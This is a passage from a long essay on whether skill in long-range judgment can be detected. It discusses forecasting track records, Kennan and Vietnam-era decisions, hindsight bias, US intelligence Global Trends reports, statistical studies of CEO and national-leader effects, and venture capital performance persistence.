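Some evidence suggests that general expectations can be mistaken for skill. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' optimism about technology helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. Caplan, by contrast, usually does well in his bets when less changes than other people expect. Either tendency can produce a long run of successes if the forecaster sticks to questions that suit it.

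Epoch AI's survey suggests that optimism about progress isn't enough to forecast well. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for the tests than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. However, 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the survey included few real sceptics.

The clearest evidence of skill would be a forecast that changed before the trend did. If AI progress slowed sharply, someone with real insight might have predicted the slowdown, while someone who merely expected fast progress would have kept predicting it. Todd thinks many of his early forecasts were too low because he assumed a rate halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. His forecasts improved once he corrected this. Evaluators should therefore compare a forecaster's score with that of a rule that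 extends the recent trend, since a forecaster who can't beat the rule may have contributed nothing beyond choosing it.

It would also help to ask questions that divide people who expect the same overall pace of AI progress, such as which abilities AI will acquire first or which companies will fall behind. A forecaster who consistently beat like-minded colleagues on these questions would have shown more than optimism. Forecasts about batteries, vaccines or fusion power would show whether their skill carried over to other fields.

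Some people are already building records that could be used this way. Brooks (2019), a roboticist known for his scepticism about the pace of AI, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. The predictions run until 2050, and he plans to grade them every year without altering the originals. He and Kokotajlo started with opposite expectations, so a change in the pace of progress would favour one of them. Staying accurate through a period that suited the other's expectations would be much better evidence of either forecaster's skill than another success in a favourable period.

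## What can be learned from looking back at grand strategies?

A grand strategy is a state's long-term plan for using military, economic and diplomatic means together. Leaders who pursue one usually leave only memos, memoirs and an outcome, rather than claims that others can check, as technology forecasters do. Historians have to work out from this evidence whether the leaders judged well or got lucky.

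Some scholars think it is hopeless to try to learn from past grand strategies because strategy is an illusion. Betts answers ten arguments for this view. One is that nobody can tell in advance which gambles are sensible, so people call a leader a genius whenever a gamble pays off. In 1940, for example, Winston Churchill refused to seek peace with Germany. He hoped that bombing, blockade and revolts in occupied Europe would bring Germany down, but Britain won mainly because the Soviet Union and the United States entered the war. Betts replies that observers can judge a choice by the odds and stakes at the time. Fighting on at poor odds was reasonable for anyone who thought peace with Hitler would be worse than the risk of defeat.

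These are most of the other objections, with the gist of his replies:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| War is so complex that results don't follow plans | Accidents ruin many plans, but not all of them |
| Leaders misunderstand their own motives and can't take in all the information | This makes mistakes more likely but doesn't rule out sound choices |
| Adversaries from another culture misread threats and signals | This counts against subtle signals, but much less against plain threats or outright military defeat |
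| Delays and breakdowns ("friction") make a plan out of date before anyone can carry it out | Simple plans with room for error suffer less |
| Armies follow their own routines, war aims grow, and politicians settle on half-measures | These are serious obstacles, but governments sometimes overcome them |

Betts concludes that leaders should be more pessimistic about their plans, keep them simple, and use force only when the stakes justify a high risk of failure. If he is right, good strategists may differ from others partly in the wars they decline to fight. That would make them even harder to identify, because no one can observe how a war that was never fought would have turned out.

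Robert Jervis explains in *System Effects* (1997) why even careful plans go wrong. States react to each other's reactions, so nobody can predict the result of a policy by adding up the separate effects of its parts. In 1890, for example, Germany let a treaty with Russia lapse. German leaders doubted that the tsar would ally with republican France and expected Britain to move closer to Germany. Russia and France were allies within four years, and Britain reached an agreement with Russia in 1907.

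In *Strategy: A History* (2013), Lawrence Freedman argues that because opponents disrupt plans, strategists should start from the problem in front of them and work towards a better position, rather than fix a route to a distant goal. The website Classics of Strategy sees "a good bit of strategic skepticism" in the book, but Freedman's view still allows for skill. It suggests that the best strategists may be those who revise their plans well, so an assessor who compared only their original plans with the results would miss much of their ability.

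### What did George Kennan get right?

George Kennan is probably the best-known example of successful long-range strategic judgment. In February 1946, as an American diplomat in Moscow, he sent Washington the "Long Telegram", which analyzed Soviet behavior. He developed the argument in an essay for James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, which *Foreign Affairs* published in July 1947 under the name "X" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2004). The essay, *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, recommended "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment" of Soviet expansion (Kennan, 1947).

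These are his main claims about Soviet power in the two documents:

| Claim | How precise was it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders usually withdraw when they meet strong resistance (1946) | No date, and "usually" allows exceptions | They left Iran in 1946, ended the Berlin blockade in 1949 and removed their missiles from Cuba in 1962 |
| The system has yet to prove that it can survive a change of leader after Stalin (1946) | A doubt, not a prediction | It survived Stalin's death in 1953 and several later changes |
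| The country will remain economically vulnerable (1947) | No measure or date | Rapid growth in the 1950s, stagnation by the early 1980s |
| If the Communist Party lost its unity, the country could go overnight from one of the strongest to one of the weakest (1947) | Conditional, no date | Close to what happened in 1990 and 1991 |
| Containment will promote "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power" (1947) | Two possible outcomes, no date | Less terror after 1953, breakup in December 1991 |

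The claim about the party is the most impressive because it describes how the collapse would happen. The last claim is the most famous and the hardest to grade. Kennan discussed what might follow if the West contained the Soviet Union for ten to fifteen years, but he didn't say the system would change by then. A lenient grader could say he was right within a decade, because Stalin's successors had released most political prisoners by then. A strict grader would point out that the breakup took 44 years, and that after fifteen years the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba.

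He could still have been wrong. The Soviet Union might have dominated Western Europe or fought a third world war, and many of his contemporaries feared one or the other. It might also have remained as repressive as it was under Stalin.

A fairer test is to compare Kennan with someone who had similar information. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the essay that same year in *The Cold War*. He thought containment would oblige the United States to prop up weak client governments all around the Soviet border, and he wanted both sides to negotiate a withdrawal of their armies from Europe. Kennan foresaw the eventual result of containment, while Lippmann foresaw an important harm, which the United States later suffered in Vietnam. Their records don't clearly show that either had better judgment.

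Kennan also opposed many of the policies that people now credit to containment. He argued against founding a separate West German state, making NATO a military alliance, and building the hydrogen bomb. He later said he had meant mainly political containment, although the essay didn't make this clear. *Kennan's public statement of containment* (American Foreign Relations) notes that even in the 1940s his other versions of the doctrine sometimes differed significantly from the essay.

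How much credit Kennan deserves depends partly on which policies worked. In a later article, Betts describes military deterrence as essential to containing the Soviet Union and crucial to winning the Cold War. If Betts is right, Kennan foresaw the result but resisted some of the means that produced it. In 1992, Kennan argued in *The New York Times* that American hardliners had delayed change in the Soviet Union. Both accounts depend on what would have happened under a different policy, so the collapse of the Soviet Union can't show which is right.

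His other long-range judgments have a mixed record. In the late 1940s he doubted that Moscow could control a communist China, and the two countries had openly split by the early 1960s. In 1983 he thought superpower relations looked like a march towards war, but the Cold War ended peacefully within a decade. In 1997 he warned that expanding NATO eastwards would encourage nationalism and militarism in Russia and harm its democracy. Russia did become more authoritarian, and it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Supporters of expansion reply that Russia might have turned aggressive anyway and that membership has protected the Baltic states.

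Kennan knew the Soviet Union very well, and his record is better than guessing would produce. But it contains only a few judgments that anyone can check. Several of them, including those on the hydrogen bomb, the danger of war in 1983 and NATO expansion, reflect the same distrust of military pressure, so they are not independent evidence.

### Was escalating in Vietnam a bad judgment at the time?

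In July 1965 President Lyndon Johnson announced that he would raise the number of American troops in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. The number eventually exceeded 500,000. About 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died, and North Vietnam won the war in 1975. Johnson's advisers were able and well informed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had been president of Ford, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had been a dean at Harvard.

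The Johnson administration had plenty of warning about Vietnam. In a Pentagon war game in September 1964, with senior officials among the players, bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in. On 1 July 1965, George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, told Johnson that nobody could assure him of victory, however many troops he sent. He predicted that heavy casualties would make it almost impossible to turn back. The same month, John McNaughton, one of Defense Secretary McNamara's closest aides, put the chance of success by 1968 at about 50%, even with 200,000 to 400,000 troops.

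So overconfidence about winning doesn't fully explain the decision. In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), Leslie Gelb and Betts argue that presidents mostly understood how poor the prospects were. They did the minimum they thought necessary to avoid losing, which they believed would be intolerable.

That belief rested partly on another forecast, that the loss of South Vietnam would topple its neighbours like dominoes. In June 1964 the CIA's Board of National Estimates had advised that if South Vietnam and Laos fell to communism, no other country was likely to follow quickly, except perhaps Cambodia. When South Vietnam fell in 1975, communists also took over Cambodia and Laos, but not Thailand, Malaysia or Indonesia.

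The best reason to call the judgment poor is therefore that the government accepted enormous losses, at roughly even odds, partly to prevent something its own analysts thought unlikely. This criticism relies only on documents available before the decision. It isn't decisive, though, because the same analysts also warned that defeat would badly damage America's position in Asia, and no forecast could settle how many lives that position was worth.

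Ball looks like the better strategist, but historians have a strong reason to quote the adviser who turned out to be right. Ball also feared that escalation would bring Chinese armies into the fighting, as it had in Korea, but it didn't. Before the Gulf War of 1991, respected critics predicted very heavy American losses, and few people remember those warnings now.

### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

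Ball's warnings also look more convincing to readers who know how the war ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect experimentally in a 1975 paper, reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave Israeli students a 150-word account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students also read a final sentence saying what had "actually" happened, and that sentence was often false.

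English-speaking students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events, and being told an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

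Learning the result is sometimes a good reason to revise an estimate. A Gurkha victory, for example, is evidence that the Gurkhas were stronger than they seemed. But in a second experiment Fischhoff told people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and their estimates still shifted by an average of 9.2 points. When he asked a third group to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, the average shift was 8.7 points. Historians face a similar task when they ask what Johnson's advisers should have expected.

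Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those told that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. In the same way, someone who knows that the Soviet Union collapsed will naturally pay more attention to Kennan's remarks about its weaknesses.

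FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three later attempts to repeat the experiments, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful one had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found the bias in many different settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect. Helping people to reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better, so historians can probably protect themselves more by reading old memos in date order than by resolving to be fair.

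### An institution that kept trying

Written forecasts avoid some of these problems. From 1997 to 2021, the US National Intelligence Council published seven *Global Trends* reports, each looking roughly 15 to 20 years ahead. Four of their target years (2010, 2015, 2020 and 2025) have passed.

The first report got some things badly wrong. According to the Atlantic Council, it predicted that by 2010 North Korea would have become a normal state, with no more tension on the peninsula, and that precision weapons would have made wars smaller and cheaper. Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock note in *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) that it did correctly predict that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq. But that prediction came true because the forecasters' own government, the United States, invaded in 2003.

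The second report appeared in December 2000, nine months before the September 11 attacks. It predicted that terrorists would become more sophisticated and try to kill large numbers of people, and it discussed unconventional threats to the American homeland. That was a useful warning about the kind of danger, but too general to help anyone stop a particular attack.

Other statements are too vague to grade. In 2004 the council warned that the United Nations and the international financial institutions risked "sliding into obsolescence" unless they adapted to new powers. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) judges that they never really adapted, but whether they became obsolete depends on how the word is defined. The council also expected American influence to decline relative to that of emerging powers. This was one of the report's most heretical findings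 at the time, and Defense One counts it as correct.

No one appears to have published a systematic score for the series. The council commissioned an academic review of the first four reports and summarised it in *Track Record of Global Trends Works*. The reviewers found that the reports "correctly foresaw the direction of the vectors: China up, Russia down" but tended to underestimate how fast things would change, especially in China. Extending the trends of the 1990s would have given the same two directions.

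The council can answer such criticism by saying that it wasn't trying to make specific predictions. According to *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), the intelligence agencies avoided long-term predictions in *Global Trends* because they thought these would be effectively meaningless. A report can be useful without predictions if it makes officials think about neglected dangers. But then its authors can't claim credit for foresight when a passage turns out to be right.

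The same gap exists across intelligence work. Friedman (2014) quotes a scholar on how accurate intelligence estimates are: "The short answer is, no one knows". *How good is your batting average?* (Marchio, 2016) describes how American officials were already checking old estimates early in the Cold War, in reviews they called "post-mortems". These reviews looked for the most important gaps in what the agencies knew.

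Vague forecasts can be scored. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, asked several readers to estimate the probability that each forecast in a document seemed to convey. Other people, who hadn't seen the document, then judged whether the event had happened. The researchers tried this on 237 forecasts, mostly about the next few years, from 14 documents by private firms and US intelligence agencies. When two judges both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time.

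The judges could settle 187 of the forecasts. Readers had inferred an average probability of 74% for events that happened and 52% for those that didn't, so the documents contained some information. The average gap between the probability and the outcome was 0.356. Giving all 187 events a 100% chance would have been almost as good, with an average gap of 0.385, because 115 of them happened. (This comparison is somewhat harsh, because the measure favours extreme answers, unlike the Brier score.) For one official estimate, a 2007 assessment of Iraq's stability, the averages were nearly the same, at 62% for events that happened and 58% for those that didn't.

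Researchers could use the same method on *Global Trends*. They would lose some material, because Lehner and colleagues left out forecasts that depended on other events, such as the warning about the United Nations. But they could compare several editions by the same institution and see whether its forecasts improved.

The institution itself is unlikely to do so. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, eliminated the group that wrote the reports. Her office, ODNI, accused the group in a fact sheet of pushing a partisan agenda and said that the draft of the next report violated professional standards. Former officials told *The New York Times* that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.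 Whoever is right, government analysts can lose their jobs over a long-range forecast long before anyone knows whether it was accurate.

### What history can still teach

People usually choose strategies to study because of how they ended. Containment of the Soviet Union is famous because the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States has also contained North Korea for more than seventy years, but the North Korean government has neither broken up nor become much milder. Someone who studied only the Soviet case would conclude that patient pressure wears down communist states, and might well have made the council's mistake about North Korea in 1997.

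Comparing several cases helps, but nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have collapsed under a softer Western policy, or whether it would have survived if Mikhail Gorbachev had never come to power. Statistical studies of heads of government try to reduce this uncertainty by comparing many leaders.

Case histories can still suggest ideas worth testing. Kennan's essay suggests that analysts should consider what holds a government together as well as how strong its military is. If Betts is right, simple plans should fail less often than complicated ones, and researchers could check this on a set of wars chosen without regard to who won.

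Investigators can also find avoidable errors in history if they limit themselves to what people knew at the time. They can check whether leaders asked what they would do if the enemy didn't give in, and whether leaders ignored good analysis they already had. The CIA's doubts about the domino theory are useful evidence because its analysts wrote them down more than a year before Johnson's decision.

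Researchers could learn more about an individual strategist by scoring everything that person wrote, rather than only the pages that later became famous. Kennan ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff from 1947 to 1949, and its papers from those years have been in print since the 1980s. Researchers could extract every forecast from them, have people who hadn't seen the originals judge the outcomes, and compare the forecasts' accuracy with that of forecasts other officials made in the same months.

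## Do the results of executives, investors and national leaders reveal skill?

Most people who make strategic choices leave few written forecasts to score, but they leave results. Companies report profits, governments publish growth figures, and investment funds tell clients their returns. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of decision makers in a common unit, but these results also reflect many things the decision makers didn't control.

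### How much of a company's profit depends on its chief executive?

Management researchers have argued for more than 40 years about the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in company performance associated with who the chief executive is. They usually measure performance by return on assets, which is annual profit as a percentage of what the company owns.

The standard method estimates a chief executive's effect on profits after accounting for the year, industry and firm. Suppose the average company earns 4% on its assets in a certain year, drug makers usually earn two points more than average, and one drug maker usually earns a point more than its rivals. Under an average chief executive, that company should earn 7%. If it earns three points more than expected each year of one executive's tenure, researchers attribute the difference to her. Repeating this for every company divides the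 variance in profits among year, industry, firm and chief executive, with some left unexplained. In a typical study from 2007, Crossland and Hambrick attributed 3.6% of the variance to the year, 11.8% to the industry, 19.1% to the firm and 13.4% to the chief executive, leaving 52.1% unexplained.

The estimate depends on the order of these steps. In *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, Quigley and Graffin (2017) attributed 18.0% of the variance to chief executives when they considered executives last, but 52.8% when they considered them first. If an executive has run only one company, the method can attribute all of the company's effect to the executive unless it accounts for the company first.

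Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that even the lower figures were mostly luck. In real data, the method attributed 17.7% of the variance in companies' profits to chief executives. He then replaced the profits with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The method still attributed an average of 13.3% of the variance to chief executives over 100 trials, although they could not have influenced those numbers.

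This happens because most executives serve only a few years, and the average of a few random numbers is rarely zero. The method attributes whatever is left over to the executive. The size of this error can be predicted from the number of results, firms and executives in the sample. Quigley and Graffin's sample has 20,348 annual results from 1,399 firms and 3,627 executives. After allowing for the firms, the method fits another 2,228 numbers (3,627 − 1,399) to the data, and each absorbs about 1/20,348 of any random variation, for a total of 10.9%. When Quigley and Graffin repeated Fitza's test on their sample, they got 11.0%.

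Fitza subtracted 13.8%, the top of his range for random data, from 17.7%. He concluded that only the remaining 3.9% of the variance could clearly be distinguished from chance.

Quigley and Graffin replied that he should have used a measure of fit that penalises a model for each extra number it can adjust. They also tried a multilevel model, which estimates how widely executives differ instead of calculating a separate value for each one. Both methods found almost nothing in random data:

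| Method | Executive effect in real data | Executive effect in random data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, ordinary fit | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, ordinary fit | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted fit | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

They were right that Fitza subtracted too much. Random data are all noise, but only about 54% of the variance in the real data was unexplained after adjustment. With about half as much noise, the amount wrongly attributed to leadership should be about six of the 18 points, not 11.

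### Luck that lasts as long as the job

The multilevel result implies that executives' contributions to return on assets have a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, in companies where that return averaged 4.6%. If this is right, six years of results would have a reliability of about 0.72 by the formula given earlier, so a board could learn a lot about its chief executive within one tenure.

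But that calculation assumes that a company's luck in one year is unrelated to its luck in the next. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the executive effect is "almost indistinguishable" from luck, whichever method researchers use.

Luck can easily last for most of a tenure. A new executive may launch a product that her predecessor developed and earn good profits from it for years. Mary Barra inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. Quigley and Graffin concede that their methods don't account for such events, but argue that the effects should roughly cancel out, because luck hides some executives' contributions as often as it exaggerates others'.

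The executive effect is a variance, so luck adds to it rather than cancelling out as it would in an average. If half of all executives add three points to profits and half subtract three, the variance is 9. If half of each group also has lasting good luck that adds four points, and the other half has lasting bad luck that subtracts four, their results are +7, −1, +1 and −7, and the variance is 25. Bad luck hides the skill of the executives who end up at −1, but luck still makes executives as a group look far more different in skill than they are.

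Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test that allows for luck of this kind. They shuffled the order in which each company's executives had served, leaving the length of each term and the company's results unchanged. They then checked whether the real terms fitted the results better than the shuffled ones. The real terms should fit better if executives matter, because performance should tend to change when the executive does. If profits drift up and down for reasons unrelated to executives, both should fit about equally well.

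A test on American mayors shows why adjusted fit isn't enough. After researchers shuffled the mayors' terms, mayors still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in local employment, or 52.5% after adjustment. Employment changes slowly, so almost any way of dividing the years into blocks will seem to explain it.

Berry and Fowler applied the test to nine measures of company performance and policy between 1970 and 2016, using data on about 395 large American firms a year. For return on assets, chief executives' real terms fitted the data slightly worse than shuffled ones. Only cash holdings showed a statistically significant effect. Nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

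This doesn't prove that chief executives are interchangeable. The test usually detects leaders who account for 15% of the variation, but it often misses those who account for 5%. A company whose executives all served equally long adds no information, because shuffling them doesn't change the fit. Competition for promotion may also leave only executives of similar skill.

Newer findings still conflict. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, introduced a method meant to describe each executive's circumstances more accurately, and it produced larger effects than the usual methods did. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, applied it to 33,996 annual results, about seven times as many as the original study. After adjustment, they attributed about a third of the variance to the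 chief executive. The share tended to be smaller where executives had served longer, as one would expect if luck inflates the effect and averages out over time.

Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, used a more practical test, which was whether knowing who the chief executive was helped to predict results that their models had not seen. Across 1,245 firms, 1,779 executives and close to 100 models, it made no substantial difference. *Contextualized CEO Effect*, a seminar paper, responds that text can reveal the effect. It reports that written information about executives' backgrounds and their firms' circumstances raised the share of variance that a model could predict by 3.54 percentage points. That gain may not come from anything the executives did, because a company about to expand may hire a different sort of person from one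 about to close factories.

Estimates of the effect range from zero to about a third of the variance, depending on the method. The more demanding tests, which allow for lasting luck or use new data, give the lowest estimates.

### Would a real effect be strategic judgment?

Even a large and undisputed executive effect would include much more than judgment. One chief executive may choose an ordinary strategy and carry it out extremely well. Another may be good at cutting costs and happen to join a company that needs to cut them. A third may take over an oil producer just before a war doubles the price of its grade of crude. The method would count all three companies' results as part of the executive effect.

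Much of the credit may also belong to other people. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019), in *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance*, studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other senior managers. The other managers affected firm performance, though less than the chief executives did, and new managers whom the chief executive had appointed had a large effect. Choosing good colleagues is a valuable skill, and perhaps a form of judgment, but someone can have it without foreseeing where an industry is heading.

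Timing is a greater problem for assessing long-horizon judgment. These studies generally credit executives with profits earned while they are in office. If an executive starts a research programme that pays off after eight years, her successor will probably get the credit, and the cost of the research will count against her. An executive who cancels the programme will look better than she should. Quigley and Graffin found that the measured effect rose slightly when they matched executives with profits one year later, but fell substantially at two and three years. The studies therefore provide little evidence about strategic choices that take five years or more to succeed or fail.

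### Do national leaders matter?

Another difficulty in judging heads of government is that voters and rivals often remove them when the economy is doing badly. Growth may then change around the time a new leader takes over, even if leaders have no influence on it.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) solved this problem by studying leaders who died in office. It covered 57 who had died of natural causes or in accidents since the Second World War and whose countries had suitable growth data. Heart disease was the most common cause. Deaths like these don't depend on the state of the economy, so the timing of the changes in leadership was effectively random.

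For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether the changes were larger than those countries' usual fluctuations. In China, for example, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. In Mozambique, it averaged −7.7% under Samora Machel, who died in an air crash, and 2.4% afterwards.

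Across all 57 deaths, the variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal fluctuations would produce. We can use this to estimate how much leaders differ. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so normal fluctuations give a five-year average a variance of 6²/5, or 7.2. Leaders added 31% of that, about 2.2, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, the country would be about 16% richer than under an average leader.

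Growth was as likely to fall as to rise after a leader's death, and the leader's age or years in office didn't predict the direction. When Jones and Olken treated each leader as having died five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes, which suggests that the method doesn't produce false effects. The effect was larger among autocrats, at 2.1 percentage points a year, and they detected none in democracies.

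Jones and Olken's results were generally still strong when they ignored the first one or two years after a leader's unexpected death, when the death itself might disrupt the economy whoever takes over. Berry and Fowler also avoided this problem by applying their shuffling test to every change of leader, with growth data from 1876 to 2010. Only three of 1,000 shuffles fitted growth as well as the leaders' real terms did. They estimate that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries but, like Jones and Olken, found little evidence of an effect in democracies.

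Berry and Fowler translate this into 1.5 points of growth a year, which they call nearly identical to Jones and Olken's estimate. But they seem to have multiplied the 6-point standard deviation of growth by 24%. Because 24% is a share of variance, the calculation should use its square root, which gives about 2.9 points (√0.24 × 6). The two studies agree that leaders matter but may not agree on how much.

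Leaders may matter less in democracies because parliaments and courts constrain them, or because elections tend to produce leaders of similar quality. Growth is also only one of the things at which a leader can succeed. A president's success in preventing a war or building a lasting alliance might not appear in these results.

### Which leaders were good?

Jones and Olken's method shows that leaders differ but not which of them were better. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings tried to find out by estimating the contribution of each national leader since 1950, using a method adapted from education research that judges teachers by their pupils' test scores.

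They start by subtracting the average growth of the leader's region in each year, so that a Latin American president isn't blamed for a crisis that hit the whole continent. What remains has three parts:

growth = leader's contribution + country's usual advantage + luck that year

To see how well different methods work, they simulated leaders whose true contributions they knew. Based on earlier research, they gave leaders' contributions a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, countries' advantages 1 point, and annual luck 5 points. Then they compared each estimate with the truth:

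| Method | Typical error, in percentage points of growth a year |
|---|---|
| Average growth during the leader's time in office | 3.22 |
| Assuming that all leaders are equally good | 1.50 |
| Easterly and Pennings's method | 1.28 |

For leaders who serve less than 20 years, average growth is a less accurate estimate of their effect on growth than assuming that all leaders are equal. Average growth also includes the country's advantage and whatever luck hasn't averaged out, so after T years the variance of the error is 1² + 5²/T. After six years that is about 5.2, which makes a typical error of 2.3 points, larger than the typical difference between leaders. The variance takes 20 years to fall to 2.25, or 1.5², which is the variance of the error from assuming that all leaders are equal.

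Easterly and Pennings make two corrections. First, they subtract part of the growth that the same country achieved under its other leaders, since that suggests how well it does whoever is in charge. Then they reduce what is left to allow for luck:

estimated contribution = ψ × (growth under this leader − γ × growth under the others)

Both γ and ψ are between 0 and 1. The first, γ, is larger when growth under other leaders is a good guide to the country's usual advantage, for instance because there are many years of data. The second, ψ, is the reliability of the corrected growth figure. It is larger when a leader serves for longer or the country's growth is steadier:

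ψ = L / (L + C(1 − γ) + E/T)

L, C and E are the variances of leaders' contributions, countries' advantages and annual luck.

Suppose a leader serves six years, and there are 44 years of data from eight other leaders. In the simulation, γ is then about 0.54 and ψ about 0.33. If annual growth was three points above the regional average under this leader and one point above it under the others, the leader's estimated contribution is 0.33 × (3 − 0.54 × 1), or about 0.8 points a year, but the 95% range runs from about −1.6 to 3.2. To be clearly better than average, the leader would have needed corrected growth of more than seven points a year above the region's.

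Few real leaders stand out that clearly. Of 646 who served at least three years and had complete growth data, Easterly and Pennings could distinguish the contributions of only 44 from zero, 26 of them positive and 18 negative. For the other 93%, growth data can't show whether the leader helped or harmed the economy.

Seretse Khama, who led Botswana from independence in 1966 until 1980, has the highest estimate. Growth averaged 9.6% a year during his time in office. The list also includes Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, but not Deng Xiaoping, who usually gets the credit for China's economic rise. China's growth was very erratic, and it was also fast under most other Chinese leaders.

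Income per person grew by 2.2% a year under Virgilio Barco of Colombia and by 2.5% under Ferenc Gyurcsány of Hungary, yet Barco is among the good leaders and Gyurcsány among the bad ones. This is because growth was so different in neighbouring countries and under each country's other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower is on the bad list partly because the method puts the United States in the same region as Western Europe, which was growing quickly while he was president, though few historians would blame him for that.

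The estimates also reflect other people's work. Emílio Médici, Brazil's military ruler in the early 1970s, has one of the highest, but many people attribute the boom of those years to his finance minister, Delfim Netto. Raoul Cédras has the worst estimate. He took power in Haiti in a 1991 coup, and foreign sanctions then crippled the economy. Growth was even worse under Goukouni Oueddei in Chad, averaging −16% for three years, but Chad's economy was so unstable that the method can't distinguish his contribution from zero.

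Which leaders stand out depends partly on the assumptions and the data. When Easterly and Pennings assumed that leaders affect growth a year later, the share who stood out fell from 6.8% to 5.1%. Other sources of growth data often produced a different list, though every list was short. *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), the published version of the study, calculates uncertainty more cautiously and reaches the same main conclusions.

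They also admit that their approach gives too little credit to leaders such as Deng or Nelson Mandela, who may have changed their countries permanently. If Deng's reforms also raised growth under his successors, the method treats part of that growth as China's usual advantage and counts it against him. It therefore penalises lasting achievements, which are what long-horizon judgment should produce.

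### Leaders can matter without anyone knowing who is good

Easterly and Pennings's result is compatible with Jones and Olken's because, as explained earlier, it is much easier to show that skill exists than to find out who has it. But a noisy record still gives some evidence of who is better. Suppose two leaders in different countries each serve six years. On the simulation's figures, the one with the higher estimate is actually better about 69% of the time. Comparing their countries' growth, after subtracting regional averages, would be almost as accurate. Easterly and Pennings call average growth "largely useless" as a measure of how much a leader contributed. It greatly exaggerates the differences between leaders, but it can still help identify the better of two. A voter who has to choose anyway can reasonably accept a 31% chance of choosing the worse leader, but with that much uncertainty,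 fast growth is a poor reason to support a dictator.

Skill is easier to detect in American football, where the aim is to win and a team plays many games every season. Berry and Fowler found clear evidence that coaches affect results, but nobody could have shown statistically that any coach was better than average until his fifth season. Adam Walsh had the best first season in the league's history in 1945, but his second was lacklustre and he never coached professionally again. When Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which all coaches were equally good, 62% had at least one first season as impressive as Walsh's.

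Bill Belichick's first 17 seasons with the New England Patriots are much harder to attribute to luck. Only five of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a record that good over so many seasons. That count uses the best coach in each simulated league, so it allows for the fact that people chose to study Belichick because he had won so much. A president who serves one four-year term has no comparably long record of results.

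### Do the same investors keep winning?

Venture capitalists come closer to making a series of long-horizon judgments than people in almost any other profession. A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension schemes, universities and other clients, buys shares in young companies, and sells them years later if the companies succeed. A fund usually runs for about ten years, but successful firms raise a new one every few years, so researchers can check whether firms that do well with one fund also do well with the next.

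*Private Equity Performance* (2005), by Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar, covered venture capital funds and buyout funds, which buy established companies. After fees, the average fund earned about as much as the American stock market. But the differences between firms were large, and firms whose funds had beaten the others tended to do so again. Researchers have found much less of this persistence among ordinary mutual funds.

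But a client can't wait ten years for a fund's final results, because the firm will want money for its next fund long before then. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with newer data in *Has Persistence Persisted in Private Equity?* They found that performance still persisted when they used final results. When they used only what clients would have known while the next fund was raising money, persistence largely disappeared for buyout funds but remained for venture capital.

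Successive funds from the same firm also overlap, which can make persistence look stronger than it is. Two funds may both hold technology shares during the same boom, for example, and so benefit from the same luck. Arthur Korteweg and Morten Sorensen allowed for this in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (2017) and still found that the best quarter of firms could expect to earn seven to eight percentage points a year more than the worst quarter. As with national leaders, these large differences were hard to use, because individual funds' results were so noisy that clients would struggle to work out which firms were in the best quarter.

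### When success brings more success

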